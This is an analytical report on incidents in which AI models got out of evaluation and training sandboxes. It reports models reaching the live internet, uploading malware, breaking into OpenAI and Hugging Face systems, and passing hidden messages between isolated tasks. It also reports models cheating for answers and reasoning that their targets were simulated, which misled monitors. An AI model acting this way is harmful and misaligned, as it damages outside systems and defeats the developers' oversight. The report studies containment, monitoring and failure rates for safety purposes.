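| Irregular's hacking tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | Missing by mistake | The models had to find a secret by any route |
| The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests | Internet open on purpose, with limits only in the instructions | The models wanted a way into a simulated network |
| OpenAI's test on a public programming contest | In place, but the model got past it | The contest rules asked for results to go online |
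| OpenAI's hacking tests in July | In place and tested, but the models got past it | No OpenAI model had ever solved many of the tasks |
| OpenAI's search training in September | In place, but with a gap | The task involved searching the web |

### Boundaries that were never in place

In the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, a model had to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Anthropic describes four incidents, covering seven runs and four Claude models, in which models gained access to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, after a similar mistake.

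These incidents show that developers can believe for months in a boundary that doesn't exist. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, and the company found it in August. The incidents don't show how well sandboxes contain a system, because the connection was open all along.

Without a boundary, the main protection left in these tests was the model's own judgement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, mostly blamed the setup, saying the models had believed that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real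 system in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt named the simulated networks the models could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. The Institute identified 19 events that went beyond the test's scope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two and another company's models for the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the Institute's testing.

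An instruction like this restricts behaviour only as long as the model follows it. Anthropic researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a single instruction at the start would have been a poor substitute for closing the connection.

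### Boundaries that did not hold

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted its results to a public website. A sandbox that has held against one model may therefore fail, unchanged, against a more persistent one.

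A much more serious failure followed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the sandbox for its hacking tests had been tested and validated, but its models combined several unknown flaws to reach the internet. They then broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The models were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and shared what they discovered. A developer who tests a sandbox against one agent at a time would underestimate the pressure that cooperating agents put on it.

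OpenAI had already closed some of the openings when its security team rebuilt the affected service after an outage in early July. The rebuild also wiped the messages. The models regained internet access on the day the rebuilt service was ready. As with the bacteria that found another way to swim, closing the known routes did not rule out others.

The next failure happened on September 20, during training on a search task. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but found a gap and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

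While the pause was in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI accepted that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September incident shows why developers should write their assumptions down. Every part of the argument that relied on there being no connection failed when that assumption proved false, and reviewers can check such an assumption before training starts.

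In October OpenAI announced that its most capable models would no longer have internet access during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the change to the series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline replacement and a large test in which the company's strongest models attacked the new boundary. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Because these virtual machines imitate ordinary computers, code that gets out can still run, whereas Tierra's programs could not run outside their virtual machine. The test cannot show how many weaknesses remain.

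OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards from training to public release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A fast stop helps only after a person or monitor has recognised the problem. A team at OpenAI had seen disallowed internet access as early as late May, before the Hugging Face break-in, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was.

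### Tasks that rewarded reaching outside

The programming contest's public instructions were to post results on a public website, but OpenAI had told its model to post them only to an internal channel. The model followed the contest's instructions. Consistent instructions might have prevented the upload, but the sandbox would still have had its weakness.

Models pushed harder against the sandbox boundary in the July hacking tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages. When models could not solve a task without cheating, they looked for the answer elsewhere and rarely gave up.

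The pressure on the models came from what they expected the test to reward, which was not always what it rewarded. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read in a public description of the test that the grader also checked how a model had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra attacks brought no extra reward.

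Training had probably contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and that training then reinforced them. The company now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. That would reduce attempts to get out of the sandbox but wouldn't make the sandbox more secure, so developers would still need to test it with tasks that can't be solved inside it.

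### What confinement costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that improving the company's sandboxes brought great cost and research delays, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold when the paper appeared in August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

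These figures measure time and money. None of the companies' incident reports compares the same agents on the same tasks with and without network access, so they don't test whether confinement reduces performance.

There are good reasons to expect some loss of performance. OpenAI's sandbox included a service that its models needed to install software, and the models exploited that service. The UK AI Security Institute gave its models internet access because they needed tools. In both cases, a useful task and a dangerous action depended on the same connection, so the functional entanglement was outside the system instead of inside it. A stored copy of the web or of common software can partly separate the two, but a model that needs today's news or an unusual program will do worse.

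A simple comparison of scores could also exaggerate the loss. Suppose an agent solves 75 of 100 tasks with internet access and 60 without it. If it solved 10 of the extra 15 by finding published answers, confinement prevented only five real solutions. Researchers would have to read the successful runs, as well as count them, to measure the loss.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

Anthropic's figures do not provide a reliable failure rate. Its July review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, mainly because the wider search included far more ordinary activity.

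Neither figure measures the chance that a sandbox fails or the chance that a model misuses an open connection. To estimate the first, Anthropic would need to know how many runs had a working boundary and how often a model tried to get past it. The second depends on how many runs had an open connection. If only 100 of a million runs had one and seven of those led to a break-in, the rate would be 7% among runs with an open connection but 0.0007% overall. The seven real cases are also not independent, since four were runs of the same test against the same target.

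The number of reported incidents also depends on who was looking. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic's own first search missed a set of transcripts. Some new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even afterwards, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. Sandboxes that contain the model seldom lead to a public report.

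Even a correctly counted incident may not show how the model usually behaves. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers later replayed that run, the model continued its attack in most of the replays, so it had stopped partly by luck in the original run.

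Repeated tests under fixed conditions give better estimates of how often a system acts harmfully than incident reports do. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, where the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% rate may poorly predict what they would do on the real internet.
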